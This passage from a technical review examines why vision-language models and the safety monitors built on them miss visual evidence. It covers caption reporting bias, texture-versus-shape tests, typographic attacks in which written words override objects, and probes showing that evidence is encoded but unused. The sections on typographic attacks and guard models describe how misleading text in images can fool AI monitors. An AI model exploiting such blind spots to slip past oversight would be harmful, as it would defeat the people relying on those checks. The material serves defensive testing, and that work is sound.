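Machine-written captions have the same gaps. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text under instructions to include counts and relative positions. The text contains more number and position keywords than MS-COCO, but many are wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right. After correction for these errors, LLaVA-1.5's data has fewer counts than MS-COCO and only slightly more positions. Many developers now use a VLM to rewrite web captions, so the new captions may have that model's omissions and mistakes.

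### Whether the omissions cause the errors

The instruction experiment gives good evidence that people leave these details out by habit, since people included them when asked to for the same photographs. It doesn't test whether the gaps in the text cause the models' errors. For that causal claim, Kamath and colleagues rely mainly on a correlation between how often a skill appears in the training text and how well models perform.

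The correlation is weak in places. It holds for counting, which is the most common of the four in LAION and the one where OpenCLIP is furthest above guessing. Molmo's data also has nearly three times as much counting as LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo counts far better. But Molmo also beats LLaVA-1.5 on position and time, even though its training text has about half as many examples of them. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo also trained on object coordinates, which the keyword search does not cover. That reasonably explains the position result, but it also means that the word counts miss some of the relevant training.

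In their one training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that annotators had produced when following the researchers' instructions. Accuracy on a counting test of 507 pictures rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, 6.9% of which involved counting, gave 50.7%. The two results differ by only 19 pictures, and chance could account for a good part of that gap. The added examples were also questions with answers rather than captions.

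Alhamoud and colleagues ran a larger experiment on negation. They used a language model to add statements about absent objects to the captions of about ten million images, checked with an object detector that the objects were absent, and fine-tuned CLIP on the new captions. CLIP's multiple-choice score on MS-COCO images rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning on the unmodified captions lowered it to 34.7%. On image search with negated queries, the share of searches that returned the right picture in the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8%, but fine-tuning on the unmodified captions also raised it, to 54.5%. So the gain in multiple choice came from the negated captions, while most of the gain in search came from extra training in general.

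Adding the missing language to the training data has often failed to help. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on four million LAION captions containing spatial prepositions. Its average accuracy on three spatial tests rose from 41.8% to 42.2%, while random guessing gives 41.7%. When they also added a copy of each caption with the preposition reversed, CLIP could not fit even the training data. It learned to separate the true caption and its reversed copy from the other captions, but not to tell the two apart.

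In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, the closest thing to a pretraining test, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. The models then had to match a caption to one of two photographs that showed the same objects with left and right swapped. Average accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing, and did not rise with the share of spatial captions. Making half the spatial statements false made no detectable difference. Accuracy stayed between 47% and 53% even when each caption's left-right opposite was placed in the same batch.

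In these models, reporting bias can't be the whole explanation, because the captions no longer had the gap. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou blame the contrastive loss, which seldom requires the model to separate two words that occur in almost identical contexts. The text vectors for "left" and "right" still had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Their dataset was tiny compared with CLIP's, but they note that contrastive models have learned left and right in a much simpler setting. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) describes that setting, where each "image" is a row of ten pixels.

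Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also looked for left and right inside ten released encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. None could match photographs to "left" and "right" captions better than chance. But for clean photographs of two objects, a probe identified the relation 77% to 99% of the time from the difference between the photograph's vector and its mirror image's vector. In cluttered scenes, probes on the whole-image vector did no better than chance, while a fixed formula applied to the patch vectors, which are what a VLM uses, was right 72% to 75% of the time. The encoders' vectors therefore contain information about left and right, even though web captions seldom mention them.

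CLIP's text encoder similarly picks up the word "not", but the word has little effect on the final comparison with the image. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on an intermediate layer of the encoder distinguish negated captions from the originals at least 99% of the time. The probes could succeed just by detecting the word, which is easy, so this result doesn't show that CLIP understands negation.

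Two results favour the data explanation. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) found that a CLIP model trained on MS-COCO images transferred better to other tasks when the captions were complete and consistent ones generated from object labels than when they were written by people. Kamath and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-trained CLIP models scored 52% when a caption put one object "behind" another, but 67% when it put the object "in the background". The word "background" is four times as common in LAION as all the spatial prepositions they had counted. The images were the same, so the more familiar wording helped the models use what their encoders had already recorded.

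A full test would pretrain encoders from scratch on the same images with two sets of captions, one written under ordinary instructions and one under instructions that ask for the missing details. The captions would need to be equally long, so that extra text alone couldn't explain a gain. Kamath and colleagues say that producing such captions at scale is beyond their resources. The results would support their claim if a model trained on captions with more negation improved more on negation than on other tasks, and if the gain grew with the share of such captions. To test for an overseer's blind spots, the comparison would also need probes on the patch vectors. If the finished VLM improved but the probes did not, the new captions would have taught the language model to use evidence the encoder already recorded, rather than taught the encoder to record more. Training on each set with a contrastive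 objective and again with a captioning objective would show whether fuller captions help only when the model has to predict their words.

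## Texture and written words as shortcuts

Training on captions also affects how an encoder recognises the things that captions do mention. An encoder can match the caption "a cat" to a picture by the animal's outline, its fur or the word "cat" on a food bowl. These cues agree in most photographs, so ordinary tests can't show which one a model uses. Researchers therefore make images in which the cues conflict.

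### The cue-conflict test

The best-known test of this kind comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects and the textures from 48 pictures of surfaces, in 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly.

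Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an older design than the vision transformer, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The score is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that name the shape's category and T the number that name the texture's. Answers that name neither don't count.

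The participants had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Most people saw a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while ResNet-50 usually labelled such images by their texture.

ImageNet may encourage this, because small details are often enough to tell its classes apart. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then restyled every ImageNet photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting, which largely preserves the outline but makes the texture useless for the task. The small-patch network reached 10.0% when trained and tested on these images. A normal ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not prevent a network from using shape.

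A ResNet-50 trained on both the original and restyled images, then fine-tuned on the originals, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%) and better at locating objects. The network trained only on restyled images was more accurate than the standard network on most kinds of distorted images, but less accurate on blurred ones.

### Why networks learn shortcuts

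*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) treats texture bias as one case of a wider problem, shortcut learning. It classifies decision rules by where they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change, while the intended rule still works.

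In a small demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, so nothing in the data showed which one the developers wanted.

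In a more serious example from medicine, a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but much less well in scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal marker, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

A shortcut can develop only if the data contain a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, such as grass in pictures of cows, and training favours that feature. A classifier only has to separate its classes, so once it can identify most cows by the grass, learning about the animal does little to reduce the loss. The contrastive loss can produce feature suppression in a similar way. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps, because the new pictures also tend to show cows on grass. The choice of architecture can help, though.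 A convolutional network could not have learned the location rule in the star and moon example.

Suppose a construction firm trains its helmet monitor on footage in which most bareheaded workers happen to stand in front of red brick. If the firm sets aside a random sample of frames for testing, the sample will contain the same association, and a monitor that detects brick instead of bare heads will pass the test. Footage from a new site would reveal the mistake.

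### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In the 2018 images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which may give it an unfair advantage. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background to white. Their test, adapted from studies of children, compares a reference image with one of the same shape and one of the same texture, and records which of the two has a vector more similar to the reference's. With the original background, ResNet-50 matched images by shape in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it matched them by shape slightly more often than by texture, while CLIP and other vision transformers matched them by shape in 70% to 80% of trials. A ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong preference for shape, so a high score on this test doesn't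 prove that a model has learned to recognise shapes.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that a network may prefer texture when two cues conflict and still rely mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. They also note that the icons in the 2018 experiment showed silhouettes, which may have led people to favour shape.

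Their own test removes one cue at a time from normal photographs. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
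|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Vision transformer (DeiT) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, which leaves texture almost untouched, so it can't have been relying on texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. However, their methods don't remove equal amounts of each cue. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The small loss under smoothing may therefore understate how much a network depends on texture.

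Comparing observers under the same filter avoids this problem. When the filter smoothed the texture, ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so the network still depended on texture much more than people did. Of the networks in the table, CLIP came closest to human performance in every column. Burgert and colleagues suggest that language supervision may explain this, but DeiT, which learned without captions, came close to CLIP in most columns, and CLIP also trained on far more images.

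Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how shape bias is scored. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a model gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all their usual classes, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of the answers named neither, and the standard score ignores them.

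People also find many of the textures hard to identify. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues built a replacement that presents shape and texture in separate pictures and scores each on its own. Agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

These objections leave part of the 2018 result intact. CNNs with standard ImageNet training favour texture on the original images, and training the same network on restyled images reverses that preference. But the score can't show that a network ignores shape in ordinary photographs, and the size of the gap between networks and people depends on the design of the images and the response screen.

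### Shape bias in vision-language models

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave VLMs the original test, leaving out 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. The models either chose one of 16 categories or wrote a short caption. The table gives their shape bias when they chose a category.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) |
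|---|---|
| Humans | 96 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22 |
| ResNet-50, trained with CLIP | 21 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32 |
| GPT-4V | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 74 |

Contrastive training on captions doesn't guarantee a strong shape bias, since ResNet-50 showed about the same bias with CLIP's training as with ImageNet training. Architecture and later training also affect shape bias. Fine-tuning the 336-pixel CLIP encoder on ImageNet cut its shape bias from 60% to 32%.

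Most of the VLMs scored between CLIP ViT-L/14 and humans, though much closer to CLIP. Gavrikov and colleagues describe VLMs as more shape-biased than their encoders, but the direct comparison only weakly supports this. Of 11 VLMs compared with their own encoders, five had a higher shape bias than the encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of these differences were statistically significant.

The task made little difference to shape bias, which averaged 63.9% for captions and 61.6% for multiple choice. Captions named either cue less often (71.0% of answers, compared with 78.9% for multiple choice), mainly because many were too general to name a category. Rewording the question had more effect, moving InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between about 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. Instructions also have a limited effect on people. When participants in the 2018 study were asked to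 ignore shape, their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

If a prompt can change the answer for the same image, the encoder's output must contain information about both cues. But the language model usually gave almost all the probability to the answer matching one cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most likely answer was usually a category that matched neither cue. An overseer's confidence may therefore not show that the image contains conflicting evidence.

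Image quality also affects how much a model relies on shape rather than texture. Adding noise raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to as much as 89.5%, and shuffling small patches reduced it to 8.4%. A monitor could therefore use different cues on grainy night-time footage than it did in daytime tests.

### Fine and coarse detail in recent models

For models of 2025 and 2026, the closest equivalent to a test of texture against shape is one of fine detail against coarse detail. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the blurred, large-scale content of one photograph with the sharp, fine detail of another. The results show that newer models still differ from people and from one another. People named the object in the coarse layer 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1%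 for Gemma 4 12B. The two Gemma models in the study named the object in the fine layer slightly more often than the one in the coarse layer.

Prompts changed these preferences by at most 15 points in the four models with detailed results. Probes on the visual tokens suggest that a partial representation failure explains this, since several cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the encoder's output. But by adding a few learned vectors to the frozen encoder's input, the researchers could steer some models towards either layer far more strongly than with prompts. Those encoders could therefore extract the detail, although their usual output made it hard for the language model to use.

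*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on images in which a phrase in sharp outlines overlapped another in soft shading. People read the shaded phrase correctly in 96.3% of the images, but no model exceeded 1%, even when the prompt explained that both phrases were there. After the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of them, so the outlines had kept them from reading it. The images use a single lettering style, and only ten people took part, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The result still matters for overseers that resize images, because the resolution can determine which content they detect. A later section discusses shapes hidden in images that moderators must check.

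In a related test of shape against colour, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025, *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*) taught GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made-up words for coloured blocks. The models tended to extend a word to blocks of the same shape rather than the same colour, usually more strongly when they saw pictures than when they read descriptions. This suggests that these models don't simply rely on whatever is on an object's surface, though it gives no information about texture.

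### Words that override objects

Words visible in a web image often reappear in its caption, which gives encoders a second shortcut. ImageNet's class labels provide this shortcut much less often. A photograph of a jar labelled "strawberry jam" probably has "strawberry jam" in its caption. An encoder that reads the label can help match or predict the caption without representing what is inside the jar, so contrastive and captioning objectives both reward reading. The digits that Bleeker and colleagues planted were an extreme version of this shortcut.

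An overseer often needs to read words in images, but problems arise when a word and an object disagree. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects with an unrelated handwritten word in view. Their 1,162 images contain 660 kinds of object and 206 words, some relevant to road safety. They also made a version of each photograph with the word covered. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

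Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the word was visible. The table shows two of these models and nine generative VLMs.

| Model | Word covered (%) | Word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
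| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

With the word visible, CLIP chose it over the object about two thirds of the time. All three LLaVA models use this CLIP encoder, yet they did much better than CLIP alone, and the 34B model did far better than the smaller two. So the encoder's patch vectors must still contain a good deal of information about the object, and many of the smaller models' errors are probably utilisation failures. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models make VLMs less vulnerable. This is true of the largest LLaVA and Gemma models, but LLaVA 13B did no better than 7B, and Gemma 12B did worse than 4B. The largest LLaVA also uses a different language model from the other two, so size may not be the only cause.

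Scores also depend on the training data. With the word visible, versions of one encoder, ViT-B/16, scored between 68% and 92%. Training on an unfiltered collection of web images gave a score of 88.7%, while keeping only the image-caption pairs that an existing CLIP model rated as well matched gave 71.2%. This may be because CLIP gives high ratings to pictures that display the words of their captions, so the filter favors them. That would fit the idea that models learn this shortcut from captions, but SCAM doesn't measure how often visible words repeat captions, and filtering also changes the data in other ways.

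Newer models still vary widely in how often they favor an object over a written word. The 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues also placed a large word across a photograph of something else and asked which option best described the image. People named the object 67.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemma 4 12B and 56.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. Neither answer is strictly wrong, since the word is part of the image. When told to go by either the object or the word, all four models with detailed results did so at least 96% of the time, which is strong evidence that they had access to both.

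### The attention heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect inside CLIP. They placed the name of a wrong category on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained two sets of probes at every layer of several CLIP encoders, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

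A word written in an image reaches the final image vector mainly through a small number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that pass information between positions. To find them, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention fell on the part of the image that contained text. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one by one, kept off those whose removal reduced errors caused by misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. Switching off at most about 10% of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet images with misleading words by up to 22 points. When the researchers turned the attention of the selected heads up or down, the written word's influence on the answer changed with it, which is direct evidence that these heads cause the effect.

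The method changes only the information that flows into CLIP's single image vector, so it doesn't affect the patch vectors that most VLMs use. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to these vectors in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They find the reading heads without labelled examples by testing many random directions in each head's output and checking which ones respond to text. For VLMs, they then set the output of those heads to zero at every patch. This made several VLMs substantially better at answering questions about images that contained misleading words.

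Both methods weaken the model's ability to read. Hufe and colleagues recommend their encoders for uses where misleading text is more dangerous than missed text. The encoders may suit classifying skin lesions, one of their test cases, but would be a poor choice for a moderator that has to catch written threats.

### From naming objects to judging safety

None of these experiments tested a guard model or hazard monitor doing its job, but some guards are built on models that were tested. ShieldGemma 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard build on Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 97.2% to 58.1% in SCAM. Llama Guard 4 derives from Llama 4 Scout, which lost 11 points. The guards' later safety training may have reduced this weakness or left it unchanged. Their task also differs from the tested one, because words in a scene can be valid evidence of a policy violation.

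Construction sites often have signs such as "Hard hats must be worn." Photographs of these signs probably have captions that mention hard hats, so an encoder could learn to associate the sign with the equipment. The sign could then count as evidence of a helmet even when the worker beside it is bareheaded. Differences between larger and smaller LLaVA models suggest that whether this changes the verdict depends on the language model.

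The texture results are harder to apply. In ordinary footage an object's outline and surface usually agree, so a monitor with a low shape bias may still make few mistakes. Some hazards, such as smoke, ice and spilled liquid, are easier to recognise by their surface than by their outline. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture than those trained on everyday objects, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns. For such tasks a stronger shape bias could make a monitor worse. But a monitor that checks for helmets might accept a yellow cap if it had learned to detect smooth yellow surfaces.

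A firm could adapt SCAM's paired design to test its own monitor, comparing the verdicts on the same frames with the sign visible and with it covered. The test would include frames with a bareheaded worker and frames without one. If covering the sign changes the verdict while the worker's head stays the same, the monitor is using the sign as evidence about the helmet. A separate set of frames with caps, hoods and helmets in several colours would show whether the monitor can recognise a helmet by more than its surface.

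## Visual evidence that is encoded but not used

If covering a sign changes a monitor's verdict, the firm learns that the monitor relied on the sign, but not whether the encoder also recorded the worker's bare head. Several research groups argue that encoders usually record such evidence and that the language model fails to use it. If they are right, the pretraining objective causes only a minority of an overseer's mistakes, and replacing the encoder would fix few of them.

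### One encoder, read in two ways

The most direct test keeps the encoder fixed and changes only how answers are read from its output. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this with four frozen encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet classifier. They first read answers directly from each encoder's vectors. They then put the same questions to VLMs that joined each encoder to the same language model, Vicuna, through a connector trained on LLaVA-1.5's data.

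Three of the six tasks involve matching. One image has a marked point, a second has four points labelled A to D, and the model must pick the one that corresponds to the point in the first image. In low-level matching, both images show the same scene in different light or from another angle. In semantic correspondence, the matching points are on the same part of two different objects, such as the left legs of two animals. In object affordance, they are on parts with the same function, such as handles. To test the encoder directly, the researchers compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and chose the most similar. For depth order, in which the model must pick which of two boxed objects is nearer the camera, they trained a small depth-estimating network on the encoder's output. In the last two tasks, the model must pick which of two pictures matches the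 style of a third, and which of several pictures shows a different object from the rest.

| Task | Guessing (%) | DINOv2, read directly (%) | DINOv2 in a VLM (%) | SigLIP, read directly (%) | SigLIP in a VLM (%) | Same SigLIP VLM, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 39.1 | 30.4 | 31.5 |
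| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 24.8 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
| Depth order | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 84.0 | 66.3 | 61.2 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Different object | 25 to 33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 58.7 | 32.0 | 30.7 |

Accuracy fell on every task when a language model had to give the answer. The SigLIP VLM scored at most about five points higher with the real image than with a blank one, and on three tasks it scored slightly lower. The VLMs also chose each answer letter about as often with a blank image as with a real one, so their answers seem to have come largely from a preference for certain letters. Scores below 25% fit this explanation, because a model that favours one letter scores below chance when that letter is rarely correct.

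DINOv2 did best on five of the six tasks when read directly, but no VLM using DINOv2 ranked first on any task. Comparing finished VLMs can therefore hide differences between encoders. In the table's one apparent representation failure, SigLIP's own vectors did no better than guessing on object affordance, so a better language model might not have helped.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. They repeated the direct reading after the connector and after the layers of the language model, and accuracy mostly held up until the last layer. Adding up to ten learned vectors to the prompt barely improved the answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples of each task and the same number of adjustable parameters. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also reduced the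 bias towards certain letters and increased attention to the marked points. The encoder was frozen while the language model was tuned, so the encoder's vectors must already have contained the information behind these gains.

### When the probe gets help that the model does not

The direct reading had an advantage because the researchers supplied the locations of the marked points. The VLM had to find the markers itself, link each one to its letter and compare several images.

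Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how much this matters in six newer VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. One probe compared vectors at the known locations, much as Fu and colleagues had done. Another saw only the vector at the final position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. On a task that involved finding the copy of a squiggle in a second image, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, the final-position probe 64% and the known-location probe 100%. The perfect score means little because the right squiggle was an exact copy, which even a crude pixel comparison would have found. The 23-point gap between the model and the final-position probe is therefore a fairer measure than the 59-point gap between the model and the known-location probe.

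Even the 64% may overstate what the model could use. When Zhang removed the part of the vector that the probe relied on, or amplified it up to fourfold, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The information was present at that position but had no detectable effect on the answer.

Semantic correspondence showed a different fault, in which the evidence was in the image vectors but didn't reach the final position, where the model forms its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8% and a probe at the final position scored 43.3%, but a probe on the image vectors at the known locations scored about 16 points higher than the final-position probe. Training only the small set of attention heads that compare the two images, about 0.02% of the parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points in the two models tested. The encoder did not change, so these errors were failures to use evidence that was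 already encoded.

Newer models also do much better on low-level matching than the ones Fu and colleagues built. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77%, Gemma 3 12B 59% and InternVL3.5-8B 54%, compared with 17% to 29% for the earlier VLMs. The test questions were not identical, but current open models no longer score near chance, as the earlier ones did in 2025.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), probes on the encoders of six VLMs could usually tell an altered image from the original, but each model's most likely answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same samples. The paper subtracts the second figure from the probe's accuracy and gets a gap of 66 to 71 points. This overstates the problem because a probe guessing between two equally common options is right 50% of the time, while a model that ignores the image changes its answer 0% of the time. The researchers also chose samples on which the models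 responded weakly, and a visible change to an image may not change the correct answer.

### Estimating the share of utilisation failures

These gaps do not measure what share of a model's errors are utilisation failures. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated that share for questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, such as the colour of a traffic light. It tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

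Their probe, VELens, reads the image vectors inside the language model, which come before the question in the input and so can't contain information from it. At each layer, VELens multiplies a vector by the matrix that the model normally uses at its last layer to choose the next word. This ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a red traffic light, VELens uses the vectors inside a box around the light and computes the share of rival colour words that rank below "red". If nine of ten rivals rank below it, the score is 0.9. A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers into a yes or no, and a second probe checks whether the model has registered the object itself. The evidence counts as encoded only if both results are positive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best pair of probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

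A probe can miss evidence that is there or report evidence that isn't, so the researchers derived bounds on the true share. Let u be the share of errors that are utilisation failures. Then

1 − P(none found) / P(none found, object degraded) ≤ u ≤ P(found) / P(found, object highlighted)

where every probability refers to images on which the model originally made an error.

Suppose the helmet monitor has made 100 errors and the probe finds no evidence in 20 of them. The researchers blur the workers' heads in the same 100 images, and now the probe finds no evidence in 80. They assume that a probe comes up empty at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when someone has merely blurred it. The probe should then find nothing in at least 80% of the representation failures, whose share of all errors is 1 − u. Those cases can't outnumber the 20 in which it found nothing to begin with, so

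0.8 × (1 − u) ≤ 0.2

and u is at least 0.75. If highlighting the heads raises the number of images with evidence from 80 to 90, the upper bound is 80/90, or 89%.

Veikherman and colleagues degraded each object with moderate random noise and highlighted it by blurring everything else.

| Model | Estimated share of utilisation failures (%) | Lower bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4 | 77.5 |
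| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 | 61.0 |

The lower bounds depend on an assumption that would fail if the probe often reported evidence that the encoder had never captured. This could happen if the language model adds its own associations to the image vectors. For example, a vector that represents a banana may rank "yellow" highly whatever the banana's colour. LLaVA's bound would fall below one half only if the probe reported evidence in more than about 69% of the cases in which there was none. For Qwen the threshold is only 40%, so its result is less secure.

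Some of the errors may also be disagreements about colour names. The researchers merged fine shades into 11 colours, counting beige as white and off-white as grey. A model that called a beige wall brown would be wrong by this standard, and if a probe found "white" in the same vectors, the disagreement would be counted as a utilisation failure.

An intervention supports the diagnosis, though not strongly. Increasing the model's attention to the object in question, using its known location, corrected 25.2% of errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference is in the predicted direction, but about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained. The intervention also made nearly 5% of the originally correct answers wrong.

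The choice of attributes matters more for whether caption training causes blind spots. Captions often name colour, material and shape. An encoder trained on captions should record colours well, so the reporting-bias account also predicts that most colour errors arise after the encoder. A stronger test would use details that captions leave out. Veikherman and colleagues note that VELens would need substantial changes to cover counting or relations between objects, and they didn't test either.

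### Tracing a safety verdict through the layers

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies safety verdicts, which are closer to an overseer's work. It introduces SSU-Bench, a set of 117 pairs in which a picture and a request are each harmless but can be unsafe together. In 57 text pairs, the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes. For a picture of a cliff edge, one request asks about standing behind the railing and the other about standing beyond it. In 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and one small region of the picture changes. One request is to wear the white helmet that is on a bench for a mountain-bike run, and in the unsafe picture the helmet is cracked.

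The model must answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it isn't. Each image pair also has a perception question, such as whether the helmet is cracked. A model that answers the perception question correctly but still approves the ride has recorded the hazard and failed to act on it. The table gives the number of image pairs or images, out of 60 unless the heading gives a different total.

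| Model | Pairs with both perception answers right | Pairs with both safety verdicts right | Unsafe images judged safe | Of those, hazard perceived | Safe images judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51 | 28 | 24 | 19 | 8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 | 15 | 39 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50 | 22 | 32 | 25 | 9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53 | 30 | 24 | 22 | 7 |

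The first three models, which the researchers studied in most detail, missed 78 unsafe images but confirmed the hazard in 61 of them. In 54 of those 61 cases, the model also correctly said that the safe image had no such hazard, so a habit of answering "Yes" doesn't explain this result. The encoder may have caused the remaining 17 to 24 misses.

To find where the verdict forms, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on the unsafe picture, replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the safe picture, and measured how far the verdict moved:

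recovery = (P(safe after patching) − P(safe for unsafe picture)) / (P(safe for safe picture) − P(safe for unsafe picture))

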